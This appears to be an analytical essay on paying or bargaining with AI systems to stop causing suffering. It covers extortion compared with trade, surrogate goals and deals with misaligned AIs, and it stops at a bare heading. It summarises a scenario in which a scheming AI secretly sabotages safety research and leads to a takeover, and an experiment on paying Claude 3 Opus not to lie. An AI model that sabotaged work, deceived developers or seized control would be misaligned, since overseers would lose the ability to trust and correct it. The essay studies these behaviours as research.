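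In Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Decide* (2009), the Superhappies propose changing the Babyeaters' life cycle so that the children become conscious only after the age at which the adults eat them. The children would still run away, scream, and even voice simple objections, but they would not be conscious and so would not suffer. In return, the Superhappies and the humans would adopt some of the Babyeaters' values, and would also have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became conscious.

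If the Babyeaters care only about the visible practice, they lose almost nothing by switching to unconscious children, and they gain two more species that follow the practice. But the Superhappies expect them to refuse, possibly because the sacrifice matters to the Babyeaters partly because the child is aware of it. In that case an unconscious child is a poor substitute, and the Babyeaters are more like the rival that values the suffering itself at 1,200.

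The Superhappies plan to impose the change by force if necessary, so for the Babyeaters it isn't really a trade, even with compensation. Compensation also has to be worth something to whoever receives it. The Superhappies ask humans to give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and promise in return to learn art and humour. One commenter on the story objected that Superhappy art and jokes would be worth basically nothing to humans or Babyeaters.

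An aligned AI designing a substitute would need to know what the rival values. The rival might want a factory's output, the sight of creatures struggling, or their real distress. Removing the suffering would remove what the rival wants only in the last case.

### When a stronger party would pay

Coase's farmer could also keep the cattle out with a fence that costs $9 a year, so he would never pay the cattle-raiser more than that, however much damage the herd could do. Similarly, an aligned AI should never pay a rival more than it would cost to stop the suffering another way, such as by blockading the rival or seizing its factories. If force would cost 250 and the rival would accept no less than 200, the price of a deal has to lie between 200 and 250, and paying 300 would be a mistake. If force would cost only 150, it would cost less than any payment the rival would accept.

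Before using force, the aligned AI has to weigh the damage from a fight, the chance of losing it, and how much it values not coercing others. A much stronger AI might still find these drawbacks small. Tomasik gives the example of Farmer Joe, who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. His side has so little power that a compromise would be more than 99 percent against slavery, and a couple of extra shirts might get him to listen to the other side's arguments.

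A stronger party might also pay because it thinks fairness requires it. In Yudkowsky's story, the human captain, Akon, notices that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than the humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters. The humans hadn't thought about compensation.

### What a rival with a chance of winning would demand

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. It gets nothing if it tries and fails. If its values are linear, it is risk-neutral and will cooperate only in return for more than half of the universe.

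Even that figure holds only if the AI completely trusts the offer. If it thought the payment had only a 51 percent chance of arriving, it would want about 98 percent of the universe (0.5 ÷ 0.51). If it thought the chance was below 50 percent, no offer would be enough.

Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Its example AI scores *w* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*). This score rises quickly at first but never reaches 1, so a few hundred dollars are worth almost as much to the AI as the whole universe. If it again expects a 51 percent chance of payment, it will prefer an offer of *x* dollars to a 50 percent chance of taking over when

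0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

This requires *x* to be a little over 393. Forethought puts the figure at about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. If the formula had 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI would want about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligent system's work.

The prices are this low because the buyers have shaped the seller's preferences in advance. An aligned AI couldn't assume that a rival built by someone else would have such preferences. Even the risk-averse AI would refuse any sum if it thought it was more likely to win than to be paid.

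Giving a rival a large share of the universe also gives it more resources to cause harm. A risk-neutral rival with half of the universe could fill it with suffering, or use it to seize the other half. Suppose the rival is indifferent to suffering, and painless methods would reduce its output by 2 percent. It would then want a little over 51 percent of the universe, because 98 percent of that share's output is worth as much to it as the output of half the universe without restrictions. The aligned AI would give up half the universe for peace, but only about one percentage point more for a promise to avoid suffering. The value of that promise would depend on how well the aligned AI could enforce it.

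### Making sure that the rival stops

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states sometimes go to war instead of settling. The sides may bluff about their strength, want something they can't divide, or be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Stastny and colleagues think that true indivisibility is rare, because the sides could hold a lottery instead of fighting. They see commitment as the main obstacle to deals between humans and AIs.

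One remedy is to pay in instalments. Suppose the rival's process runs in ten batches, each of which costs 20 more to run painlessly and would otherwise cause harm worth 100. The aligned AI pays 30 after each painless batch. If it ever fails to pay, the rival loses only the 20 it spent on that batch and can go back to the old method. But the aligned AI could keep the last 30, because there would be no more batches for the rival to run the old way. Escrow would solve this if the two AIs could find a third party they both trusted to hold the money from the start and release it once the rival had done its part.

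Whoever releases the money has to know whether the rival has switched. Suppose the rival gets its 300 unless an inspector catches it cheating, in which case it gets nothing. If it complies, it bears the extra cost of 200 and comes out 100 ahead. If it cheats, it avoids that cost and keeps the whole 300 if it isn't caught. So a risk-neutral rival will comply only if the chance of detection is more than two-thirds.

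At a price of 600, a chance of detection above one-third would be enough. In general, the chance must be greater than 200/*P*. The aligned AI can make up for weak inspection by paying more, but that also increases the leak. A bond avoids that problem. If the rival put up 700 of its own resources and lost them if the inspector caught it, a 20 percent chance of detection would be just enough at the original price of 300.

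Suffering is also harder to inspect than a herd of cattle. A painful program and a painless one might produce identical paperclips, so the inspector would have to look inside the rival's systems and know which computations suffer. The contract could instead list the algorithms the rival may use, but the rival might not want to show its code to a competitor that could search it for weaknesses.

Distance makes such agreements harder to reach and enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Delegates sent as digital transmissions from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. The congress could send inspectors, but the inhabitants of a galaxy who had broken the agreement might destroy them and deny having done so.

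Tomasik thinks a similar mix of factions in every galaxy might work better, because each could keep the others in check. Agreement would be easiest before anyone sends out the first probes. The parties could then give each faction its own region of space or build the compromise into every probe. But he doubts that complex AI systems can keep their goals unchanged over billions of years, and an early agreement might not last if the parties' goals changed.

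Superintelligent AI might help write and enforce better contracts. Stastny and colleagues suggest leaving some terms for a future superintelligence to settle through an idealised bargaining procedure. The superintelligence could also use old records and better tools for reading an AI's motives to judge whether that AI had kept its word. An AI that expected such a judgment would have a reason to keep its word long before anyone could check.

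Judging compliance later works better for some harms than for others. A later judge can withhold money from an AI that secretly sabotaged a research project, but it can't undo years of suffering. So an aligned AI buying an end to suffering would still want inspection from the start, or control over something the process causing the suffering needs, such as its power supply. Both sides would also have to trust the judge, which is difficult if one of them built it. Better enforcement also can't help when no price is acceptable to both sides, as with the rival that values the suffering at 1,200.

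### Many buyers

The deal gets harder if several parties want the same suffering to stop. Suppose the rival would stop for 300, and ten AIs would each pay up to 100. None of them would pay the full price alone, but if they split it equally, each pays 30 and comes out 70 ahead. However, any one of them would be 100 ahead if the other nine paid the whole price, so each has a reason to wait while the suffering continues.

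The problem remains even if each of the ten values prevention at 1,000. Any one of them would then gain by paying the full 300, but each would still prefer to let another pay.

The buyers could make pledges that take effect only if they add up to 300. If each pledged 30, nobody could withdraw without ending the deal, and nobody would lose money if the deal failed. But a buyer might still hold back if it expected the others to make up the difference. Taxation, which Forethought favours for goods that many people value slightly, would prevent this, but only if some authority could tax all ten AIs. If there are many potential sellers, the buyers also have to consider whether paying one will attract others.

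### Deals with early misaligned AIs

In recent proposals, humans are the buyers. Stastny and colleagues imagine an AI company in March 2028 whose new system, CoCo-Q, secretly wants power but is too weak to seize it. It does most of its work properly but occasionally sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will notice. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned. This eventually leads to an AI takeover.

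CoCo-Q has little to gain from this, because its successor may want something quite different. Stastny and colleagues use made-up probabilities to illustrate the possible gains from a deal. If the early AI sabotages its developers' work, humans end up in control 50 percent of the time, the early AI 1 percent and later AIs 49 percent. If it cooperates, humans end up in control 90 percent of the time and later AIs 10 percent.

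On these figures, humans could promise the early AI 2 percent of the future if they stay in control. For an AI with linear values, this promise would be worth 1.8 percent of the future (0.9 × 2), compared with the 1 percent it could expect from sabotage. The expected human share would rise from 50 percent to 88.2 percent. But if the AI thought there was only an even chance that humans would keep their promise, the offer would be worth 0.9 percent, and humans would have to promise more than 2.2 percent.

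In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and reveal any security flaws it knew about. The company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since the AI can't own property or sue. The foundation would release some of the money as the company confirmed that the AI was cooperating. It would invest most of the rest until the world was stable and someone could check the AI's whole record.

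Forethought's proposal relies more on regular wages, with deferred payment for work that is hard to assess. Forethought also recommends paying AIs to reveal their goals. If people let a misaligned AI spend its money as it liked, subject to some vetting, its purchases would show what it wanted. Forethought acknowledges that giving money to such a system is dangerous, but compares the wages to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their power to stage a coup, and it may make them less inclined to try.

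AIs have good reasons to doubt such offers. Their developers control almost everything they see, and researchers often put them in invented situations without telling them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for AI companies to attach a reliable "honest" tag to genuine offers and to compensate AIs that they have deceived in safety tests. A promise from one running copy of a model also may not bind the others, which makes it unclear who the seller is. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows about it.

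Transformer also reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. They wanted to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

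This is weak evidence about rivals, because Claude was objecting to tasks, not giving up a harmful project for money. But it suggests that a buyer shouldn't assume an AI wants money.

Both proposals are mainly meant to buy honest work and prevent a takeover, so neither depends on the AI having caused any suffering. Their difficulties become worse if the AI wants suffering. Stastny and colleagues say that some AIs that want vast resources could still be good partners, and that it matters more whether the AI wants things people find "deeply abhorrent". They guess that most AIs' goals would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them.

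If they are wrong about a particular AI, the foundation can't solve the problem. Its trustees could refuse to pay for anything harmful, which would keep the leak small. But an AI that wanted only suffering would have no use for money it couldn't spend on suffering, and so no reason to cooperate. An AI that also wanted paperclips could still accept payment in paperclips.

Suppose the trustees placed no restrictions on an AI that wanted only suffering. With the 2 percent offer, its expected share of the future would rise from 1 percent to 1.8 percent, while the human share would rise by 38.2 percentage points. If control by later AIs is neither good nor bad, the deal makes things worse only if each point of the future this AI controls is more than about 48 times as bad as a point humans control is good. Some people would say that a future built for suffering is easily that bad, and they would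 rather risk control by a later AI whose goals are merely strange.

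## Telling a trade from extortion

Suppose three rivals are each about to cause suffering that the aligned AI would give up 1,000 units to prevent, and each asks for 300 units not to. Their reasons for causing it differ. The manufacturer is the paperclip maker described earlier, which causes suffering only as a by-product and could avoid it by giving up 200 units. The sadist wants the suffering for its own sake and values it at 200 units. The racketeer has no use for the suffering, which would take 50 units to produce, and plans to produce it only because someone will give up resources to prevent it.

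If all three are certain to go ahead unless the aligned AI pays, it has the same reason to pay each of them. Paying leaves it 700 better off than refusing, and the rival gains too. Tobias Baumann describes a simpler case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and she has $11,000. If she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. Both do better if he pays than if she presses it, and Baumann concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

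To tell a trade from extortion, we can ask what each rival would do if nobody could pay. The manufacturer and the sadist would cause the suffering anyway, while the racketeer would keep its 50 units. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar line in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If your neighbour wants to put up a building and you pay him not to, you get something for your money. If he drew up the plan only to sell you its cancellation, you would have been just as well off without him. Nozick called such a deal an unproductive exchange and put blackmail in the same class. Wysocki, in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, reads him as holding that an exchange can be banned just for being unproductive, even if it violates nobody's rights.

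### The argument step by step

The case for calling only the racketeer an extortionist goes like this:

1. The default is what the rival would do if nobody could pay it.
2. A deal is a trade if both sides prefer it to the default.
3. A proposal is extortion if the rival commits itself to making the buyer worse off than the default unless the buyer pays, and does so to get the payment.
4. By default, the manufacturer and the sadist cause suffering that the aligned AI scores at −1,000. Paying them brings its score up to −300.
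5. By default, the racketeer causes no suffering, so the aligned AI's score is 0. Paying brings it down to −300, and refusing brings it down to −1,000.
6. So the manufacturer and the sadist are offering a trade, and the racketeer is committing extortion.

The definitions in steps 2 and 3 are close to Baumann's. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than not carrying it out. The racketeer meets this condition because it would waste 50 units, but the other two don't, because they would get what they wanted. The post also notes that ordinary negotiators threaten each other all the time, but only with walking away. The manufacturer does this when it says it will carry on unless it gets 300.

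The sadist has the ugliest motive of the three, but it isn't extorting the aligned AI, because the AI is no worse off for being able to make a deal with it. If such a deal is wrong, it must be for another reason.

Step 1 is the easiest to doubt. Baumann suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were only maximising its own utility, but he calls the notion vague.

### Three harder cases

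Suppose a rival could run painful programs that use 50 units of resources and produce data worth 40. It wouldn't run them for the data alone, but it will if it also expects a payment. By the no-payer test this is extortion, even though the rival has a use for the programs. If the data were worth 60, the same proposal would be a trade, even if the rival cared only about the payment. The test depends on what the rival would have done with no one to pay it, so its motives matter only as far as they affect that.

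The buyer may have to guess the rival's true motive, which is hard to find out. Suppose the suffering would be a loss of 1,000 to the buyer, and the buyer thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival would have caused it even if nobody would pay to prevent it. The buyer's expected loss with no payer is then 1,000*p*, so a payment of 300 improves on that only if *p* is above 30 percent.

A rival might also begin as an honest manufacturer and then expand. Suppose it runs ten batches, each causing harm worth 100, and would switch to a painless method for 30 a batch. Once it learns that the aligned AI will pay, it announces fifteen batches and asks for 450. If it has no other use for the extra five, then under the test 300 of the price is payment for a trade and 150 is extortion. The aligned AI gains 550 from the deal compared with the ten batches the rival would have run anyway, though it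 would seem to gain 1,050 if it measured from the announced plan. The rival could get the same effect without adding batches by choosing a more painful process than it needed.

The most awkward case is a racketeer that expects someone to pay and so rewrites its own goals to really value the suffering at 200. If nobody could pay from now on, it would still cause the suffering, just like the sadist. If nobody had ever been able to pay, it would never have changed its goals. The test must therefore specify when the possibility of payment is removed. Removing it before the racketeer changed its goals shows whether the buyer is worse off because it was known to be willing to pay, while removing it now shows what will happen if the buyer refuses today.

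A company might instead build an AI that sincerely wants suffering and then collect the payments. The AI would always pass the test, even though the company would fail it. In other cases, there may be nobody to blame. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. He may have caught them by accident while photographing someone else. But perhaps only photographers who work near places where lovers meet earn enough to stay in business. None of them planned to extort anyone, yet couples pay as if they had. Harmful AIs could become more common in the same way, if payments helped them survive and spread.

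### Which baseline?

Philosophers who write about coercion face the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate. A threat, unlike an offer, proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline unless they comply. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave regularly proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer, and the slave would prefer the moral one.

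In *Coercion* (1987), the standard work, Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. He considers a proposal coercive if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, often by violating the recipient's rights, and if the threat leaves the recipient no reasonable choice except to give in. A racketeer who threatened harm worth only 5 units would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

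A third option is to ask what would have happened if the parties had never met. This resembles a suggestion by the philosopher David Zimmerman, who imagines a destitute person on an island being offered work for very low pay. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because the worker would have done better without the employer's interference. An aligned AI would be in a similar position if a rival wrecked its means of protecting the victims and then demanded concessions in return for their safety.

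To see how the three baselines differ, suppose a rival's factory has caused suffering on the rival's own territory for a century, and the rival now offers to close it for 300. Suppose also that the victims have a right not to suffer like this. The aligned AI isn't suffering itself, but we can treat it as paying on the victims' behalf, as parents pay a ransom for a child.

| Baseline | The rival opened the factory to make paperclips | The rival opened the factory to get the aligned AI to pay |
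|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | Offer | Offer |
| What the rival is entitled to do | Threat | Threat |
| What would have happened had they never met | Offer | Threat |

After a century, the suffering is normal whatever the rival originally intended. The rival was never entitled to cause it, so both factories are also judged the same under the moral baseline. Only the last baseline distinguishes the manufacturer from the racketeer.

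Even that baseline can give a different result from the no-payer test. If the rival had opened the factory to extort money from someone else, the suffering would have happened without the aligned AI, so closing the factory for 300 would count as an offer to the aligned AI. But the rival wouldn't have opened the factory if nobody at all could pay.

A moral baseline is hard to apply to moral trade, because the parties disagree about what each is entitled to do. Paul thinks he has a right to eat meat, so he would see his proposal to stop in return for Victoria's donation as an offer. If Victoria thinks that animals have a right not to be killed for food, she could see the same proposal as a demand for ransom. They can't agree on which it is without resolving the moral disagreement that made the trade possible.

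Using the buyer's preferences instead would make far too many deals coercive. In a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr counts this offer as coercion. By the same reasoning, Paul would have coerced Victoria if he had suggested their deal.

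Mitchell Berman avoids baselines by asking whether the threatened act would itself be immoral. On that view, the manufacturer's proposal is as wrong as the racketeer's, since both threatened acts would cause the same suffering. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, thinks this account is incomplete. He argues that a bluffed threat to do harm is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. If so, making the threat is itself part of the wrong. This fits the racketeer better than the manufacturer, because the racketeer creates a danger to sell protection from it, while the manufacturer would run the factory anyway.

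The *Notes* add that Wertheimer allows different baselines for different questions, which seems right here. The aligned AI must predict what the rival will do next to decide whether a payment today will prevent any suffering. A moral baseline is more relevant to whether the rival deserves blame. The no-payer test is the best guide to whether the aligned AI should let others know that it pays for such things, because the test identifies the harm that exists only because someone might pay.

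The parties will also argue about the default, because it affects the terms of the trade. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought it was normal for a country to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to move the default by claiming that they can't control their army or that their president is crazy. A rival AI could say that its factories run themselves and that it needs help to stop them.

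### The extortion problem in economics

Economists have had a version of this argument about Coase's theory. Schlicht (1996), in *Exploiting the Coase Mechanism*, considers a plan to build a smoky factory in a residential district. The owner has the right to pollute, and the factory would make a profit, but it would do far more damage than it was worth, so the residents would pay to stop it. Schlicht argues that any entrepreneur could make money by proposing such a factory without meaning to build it.

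The problem gets worse with every vacant plot. Suppose the homes in the district are worth 1,000 in total, and there are ten plots where a factory would each earn 50 and cause 300 in damage. If ten entrepreneurs each ask for 150 to drop their plans, the residents would have to pay 1,500, which is more than their homes are worth. Schlicht concludes that demands like these could prevent anyone from using the land for housing in the first place.

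This is a problem for the no-payer test too. Each factory would be profitable, so an entrepreneur might well build it if nobody could pay to prevent it. Each proposal could then pass the test, even though its proposer never expects to build anything. An aligned AI facing many rivals with profitable but painful projects could go broke on deals that would each be a fair trade on its own.

Coase thought such manoeuvres wouldn't change the outcome. Other economists argued about extortion through the 1960s and 1970s, and Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that their conclusions about Coase's theorem depended on their models' assumptions. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone has full information, the racketeer's threat only moves 300 units from one AI to another. If the racketeer first has to spend 30 units on equipment to make the threat believable, those units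 are wasted. And if the aligned AI wrongly thinks the racketeer is bluffing, the suffering may happen.

### How threats could undo the gains from trade

Forethought considers threats a serious objection to its own hopes for moral trade. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had "never been in the picture".

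Even a few executed threats could do enormous damage if bad things weigh more than good ones. On some moral views, they do. This could also be true in practice if suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for it. For example, suppose 1 percent of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm would then outweigh all the good the other 99 percent could do.

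Some views also limit how much good there can be but not how much bad, and count the two separately. On those views, extra good things eventually stop adding value, while each threat carried out still makes the future worse. Forethought thinks a mostly great future would be unlikely if such a view is correct.

Threats could do harm even if nobody ever carried one out. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion without getting any back. A law against threats might help, but it isn't obvious to Forethought that every side would accept one or that it would last. Forethought still recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some drawbacks.

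Forethought says there is very little public writing on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them, so researchers are reluctant to publish. It also says it hasn't looked into the problem deeply. It argues that threats could matter a great deal but doesn't estimate how common they would be.

An aligned AI could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, as the United States says it does with terrorists' ransom demands, so that no one gains by threatening it. But Baumann sees no clear winner even between agents that can predict each other perfectly, because the threatener could commit just as firmly to carrying out the threat. A buyer with this policy would also turn down a good trade if it mistook the manufacturer for a racketeer.

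### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make executed threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named the idea the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she changes her goals to also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the change works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out his threat, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

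Alice may still hand over her money, since she now dreads the sphere as much as death. Baumann thinks this is right. If the change made threats less profitable, Bob might punish her for it by targeting her original goals, and if it made them more profitable, she would face more threats.

Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed, or he will keep threatening her life. Once she has changed, though, she has a reason to hide it, because people who know about the sphere may threaten her with it. Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand or, for an AI, building in the surrogate goal from the start. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he names private information as a major obstacle, because neither side may know how attractive the different threats are to the other.

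An aligned AI could use a surrogate goal against the racketeer, who might then threaten to burn its own resources instead of making anyone suffer. A surrogate goal wouldn't help against the manufacturer or the sadist, because neither chose the suffering for its effect on the buyer. The safest surrogate goal would take effect only in response to a threat, so that Alice didn't waste effort looking for stray platinum spheres. But that requires a reliable way to tell threats from trade, which Baumann says is quite difficult.

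In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a language model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

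They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of surrogate threats and suitable responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to spot a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

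The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that made the final decision was never shown the surrogate threat. If it had been, it might have refused to give in, because burning money would hurt nobody.

Fine-tuning brought the responses closest to the target, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order of the top two is less certain, because Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and tested it on about a third of the scenarios. GPT-3.5 also often refused to translate threats, so the three-step procedure got usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

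They also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone having made a threat. The model was supposed to behave in these as it had before. The three-step procedure changed its choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, and the fine-tuned models changed theirs by about 9 percent. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 percent when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 percent when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on those tests.

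These models are all several generations old, and newer ones might follow even the simple prompt well. Before adding any surrogate goal, the researchers had to adjust the instructions because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The scenarios also left out the threatener's side, since the model could only give in or refuse and no opposing agent chose which threat to make. So the experiment shows that a model can treat a harmless surrogate threat like a real one, but not that an extorter would believe this and switch to the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that real targets have more options. For example, a business could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it isn't clear what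 the equivalent response would be to someone burning their own money.

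## Whether payment leads rivals to adopt harmful goals

In his paper, Ord admits that moral trade could reward bad behaviour, as when someone starts eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Unlike someone who only pretends to eat meat, this person causes animals to die until the payment comes. Ord compares the problem to insurance, which makes people more careless about risks because someone else will pay for the damage. He accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he sees little danger that they would make things worse overall, because people who strongly believed that offers of some kind were doing harm "would simply stop making such offers".

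### Testing Ord's reply

Suppose ten rivals each cause suffering that the aligned AI values at −1,000 a year, and each will stop if paid 300 a year. With no deals, the aligned AI loses 10,000 a year. Paying all ten costs it 3,000 a year, which leaves it 7,000 a year better off than with no deals.

Forty other rivals, which had no interest in causing suffering, then hear about the payments. Adopting the same goal would cost each of them the equivalent of 50 a year, and all forty do it. The aligned AI now pays fifty rivals a total of 15,000 a year. If it had never paid anyone, it would have lost only 10,000. Paying became worse than never paying when the 24th newcomer joined, because 34 payments come to 10,200.

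According to Ord's reply, the aligned AI should now stop paying. If the forty newcomers drop their new goal when the payments stop, the AI goes back to losing 10,000 a year, and the reply works. But if the new goals are permanent, all fifty rivals will cause suffering, and the AI will lose 50,000 a year. Paying 15,000 is much better, so the AI will keep paying, even though it knows its offers made things worse.

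Stopping the payments makes sense if more than 35 of the forty newcomers would then drop the goal. If exactly 35 did, the remaining fifteen rivals would cause a loss of 15,000, the same as the cost of paying everyone.

The reply also works if the aligned AI foresees the problem and never makes an offer. But it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the forty will adopt the goal permanently is above about 58 percent. If it thinks the chance is even, the offer is a good bet, because the AI is as likely to gain 7,000 a year as to lose 5,000. A buyer could therefore make a reasonable offer and still end up trapped.

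Ord also writes as if buyers would all stop together. A family that pays a ransom gets its own child back, while any extra kidnappings mostly happen to other families, so every family might still pay even if it believes that ransoms do more harm than good.

### Why a well-behaved seller doesn't get paid

Bård Harstad studies a related problem with tropical forests in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2013). In his model, a seller owns a forest and a buyer wants to keep it standing. In each period, the buyer first decides whether to buy the forest. If he doesn't, the seller decides whether to cut it down. The game ends when the forest is bought or cut. Unlike most buyers, this one doesn't want to use what he buys, so he is happy not to buy as long as the forest is left standing.

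If the seller expects the buyer to buy soon, she will leave the trees alone and wait for the money. But then he has no reason to pay. If she were certain to cut, he would buy immediately, so she would do better to wait for his offer. Unless the price is very low, the only equilibrium in which they use the same strategy in every period is for both to act at random.

Let *C* be what the seller would earn by cutting, *E* the buyer's loss if she does, and *P* the price. Let *δ* be the value of a gain in the next period as a fraction of the same gain now. If protecting the forest costs nothing, the buyer buys in each period with probability *b*, and if he doesn't, the seller cuts with probability *c*:

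*b* = *C*(1 − *δ*) / [*δ*(*P* − *C*)]

*c* = (1 − *δ*)*P* / (*E* − *δP*)

Suppose the owner would gain 200 from cutting the forest (*C*), the buyer would lose 1,000 if it were cut (*E*), the price is 600 (*P*), and both sides discount the next period by a factor of 0.9 (*δ*). In each period, the buyer then has about a 5.6 percent chance of buying (*b*), and if the forest is unsold, the owner has about a 13 percent chance of cutting it (*c*). The forest has only a 31 percent chance of ending up with the buyer, although an immediate sale would leave each side 400 better off than cutting.

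Harstad mentions a real case in which waiting went badly. Villagers in the Solomon Islands had agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for money from the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

The seller can do better by making cutting more tempting. If she builds a logging road that raises *C* to 400, the chance that the buyer buys in each period rises to about 22 percent at the same price. Her expected payoff, *C*/*δ*, rises by 222, from 222 to 444, although the road adds only 200 to the value of cutting. She gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, and she loses if she comes to care about the forest herself. If she values keeping it at 100, her payoff falls to 211, even including that 100, because the buyer knows she is less likely to cut.

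A rival AI could be in a similar position. If it could cause suffering but has no wish to, the aligned AI has no reason to pay it. Coming to value suffering would have the same effect as building the road.

However, Harstad's model doesn't include the decision to build the road. He infers the seller's incentives from her payoffs and takes the hostage as given, without asking how payment affects hostage-taking. He also assumes that the buyer can avoid negotiating and that the price is higher than what the seller would earn by cutting, and he calls these assumptions strong and crucial. Unlike logging, suffering builds up over time, so a buyer has more reason to hurry once it has started. That could give a rival another reason to start.

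More buyers may not help. In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad found that the forest disappears faster when several buyers want to save it.

### Bargaining with a different goal

Economists use the term strategic delegation for choosing a negotiator whose preferences differ from your own. For example, a home seller might hire an agent who hates accepting low offers.

Suppose the aligned AI would pay up to 1,000 to prevent some suffering, and a rival would lose nothing by stopping it. The Nash bargaining solution sets the price halfway between their limits, at 500. If the rival instead lets another AI negotiate, one that really values the suffering at 800, the price rises to 900. The negotiator gains 100 by its own standards, but the rival gains the full 900 by its standards because it never wanted the suffering.

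A negotiator that values the suffering above the buyer's limit will lose the deal. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be 600 or 1,000, and the rival has to choose a negotiator before finding out which. One that values the suffering at just under 600 can make a deal either way, for an average price of about 700. One that values it at 800 can make a deal only if the limit is 1,000, so it brings in an average of 450, and the suffering goes ahead half the time.

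Harmful goals can also spread without anyone choosing them. Researchers who study the evolution of preferences look at which preferences make their holders more successful and therefore more common. Suppose AIs spend their income on making copies of themselves, and payments let the harmful ones make 30 percent more copies in each generation than the others. If the harmful AIs start as 1 percent of the population, they will be a majority after 18 generations, even if none of them predicted the payments. The buyer might run out of money long before then, but the harmful AIs would still exist.

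Both arguments hold only if the buyer can tell what the other side wants. If the aligned AI can't tell whether a negotiator values the suffering at 0 or at 800, a real change of goal won't raise the price, and the rival would do better to pretend its goal has changed.

### What AI changes

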